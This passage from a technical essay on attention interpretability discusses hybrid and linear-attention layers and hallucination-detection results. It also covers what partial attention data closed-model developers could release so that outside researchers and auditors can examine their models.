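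Many designs also make the matrix decay. If it halves at every step before the new token is added, the implied weights become 0.5, −0.5 and 1. More elaborate update rules can erase part of what earlier tokens added, so the effective weight on a token depends on every key that came after it.

Attention patterns give a partial view of models that mix both kinds of layer. In Kimi K3, even a complete set of softmax patterns would cover only about a quarter of the layers. Experiments that overwrite the state at one position and read the state at another don't have this problem, because they don't depend on how the layer moved the information. Volodichev and colleagues' code doesn't yet handle sliding-window layers either, so a developer may have to write new extraction code for each design.

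### Closed models and partial access

These tools help outside researchers only if the developer runs the tools for them or releases the weights. Blum and colleagues describe production uses that include Google's misuse probes for Gemini, Anthropic's probes on live traffic, and Anthropic's checks of models before release. In each case the developer examined its own model. An interface that returns only text, or text with token probabilities, doesn't provide the states needed for a reconstruction.

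People without access to a closed model's attention weights can still have an open model read its answer, as in Volodichev and colleagues' experiments and *Grounding Probes*. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reader, using sinks and states, scored an F1 of 0.776 on HaluBench and 0.674 on TRIVIA+. The best of nine language models prompted to judge the same answers scored lower on both, at 0.755 and 0.655, but higher on RAGTruth, at 0.623 compared with the reader's 0.566. The reader's attention patterns can help show that an answer has no support in the source, but because they are not the closed model's, they can't show which passage the closed model attended to when it wrote the answer, or whether it obeyed a planted instruction.

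A developer who doesn't want to release full patterns has several cheaper options. The sizes below are for the same 10,000-token text.

| What the developer supplies | Size | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each head's average previous-token, induction and sink scores | 6 KB, once per model | Label the heads, but not follow them on a particular prompt |
| The last token's weights in 41 chosen heads | 0.8 MB | Compute a focus score and see where those heads read from |
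| Five numbers per head and token, such as the shares on the prompt and the first token | 0.2 GB | Run hallucination detectors and see when a head leaves its sink |
| Every weight above 0.01, with its position | Up to 4 GB | Follow strong links and see which tokens competed for attention |
| One table per layer, averaged over heads | 6.4 GB | Compute rollout, flow and best-route scores |
| All patterns | 205 GB | All of these |

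Summaries of attention weights can be useful for more than detection. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) estimated which parts of an image a model relied on at each step of its reasoning. They averaged each head's attention to each region, then fitted one coefficient per head to predict how much masking the region would change the output. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the predictions scored 0.72 for agreement with the measured effects, compared with 0.40 for attention averaged equally over heads and 0.31 for random guesses. A gradient-based method scored 0.71 but took 2.6 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 0.024 seconds for the fitted method. A developer could run the masking experiments once and publish the coefficients along with the averages.

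The table doesn't show what a head copied or why it attended where it did. A developer could multiply each weight by the length of the vector the head carried over, which would reveal large weights on tiny vectors without taking up more storage. To show why a head attended to a position, the developer would have to compute QK attributions itself and release the results for prompts the outsider chooses.

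Partial access doesn't fully protect the QK maps, because even two weights per row give an outsider an equation that constrains the map. An outsider who receives only summaries also has to trust the developer's calculations. The developer could let an auditor pick a few short prompts at random, supply the full patterns for those, and have the auditor recompute the summaries. All 1,024 patterns for a 500-token prompt take about half a gigabyte.
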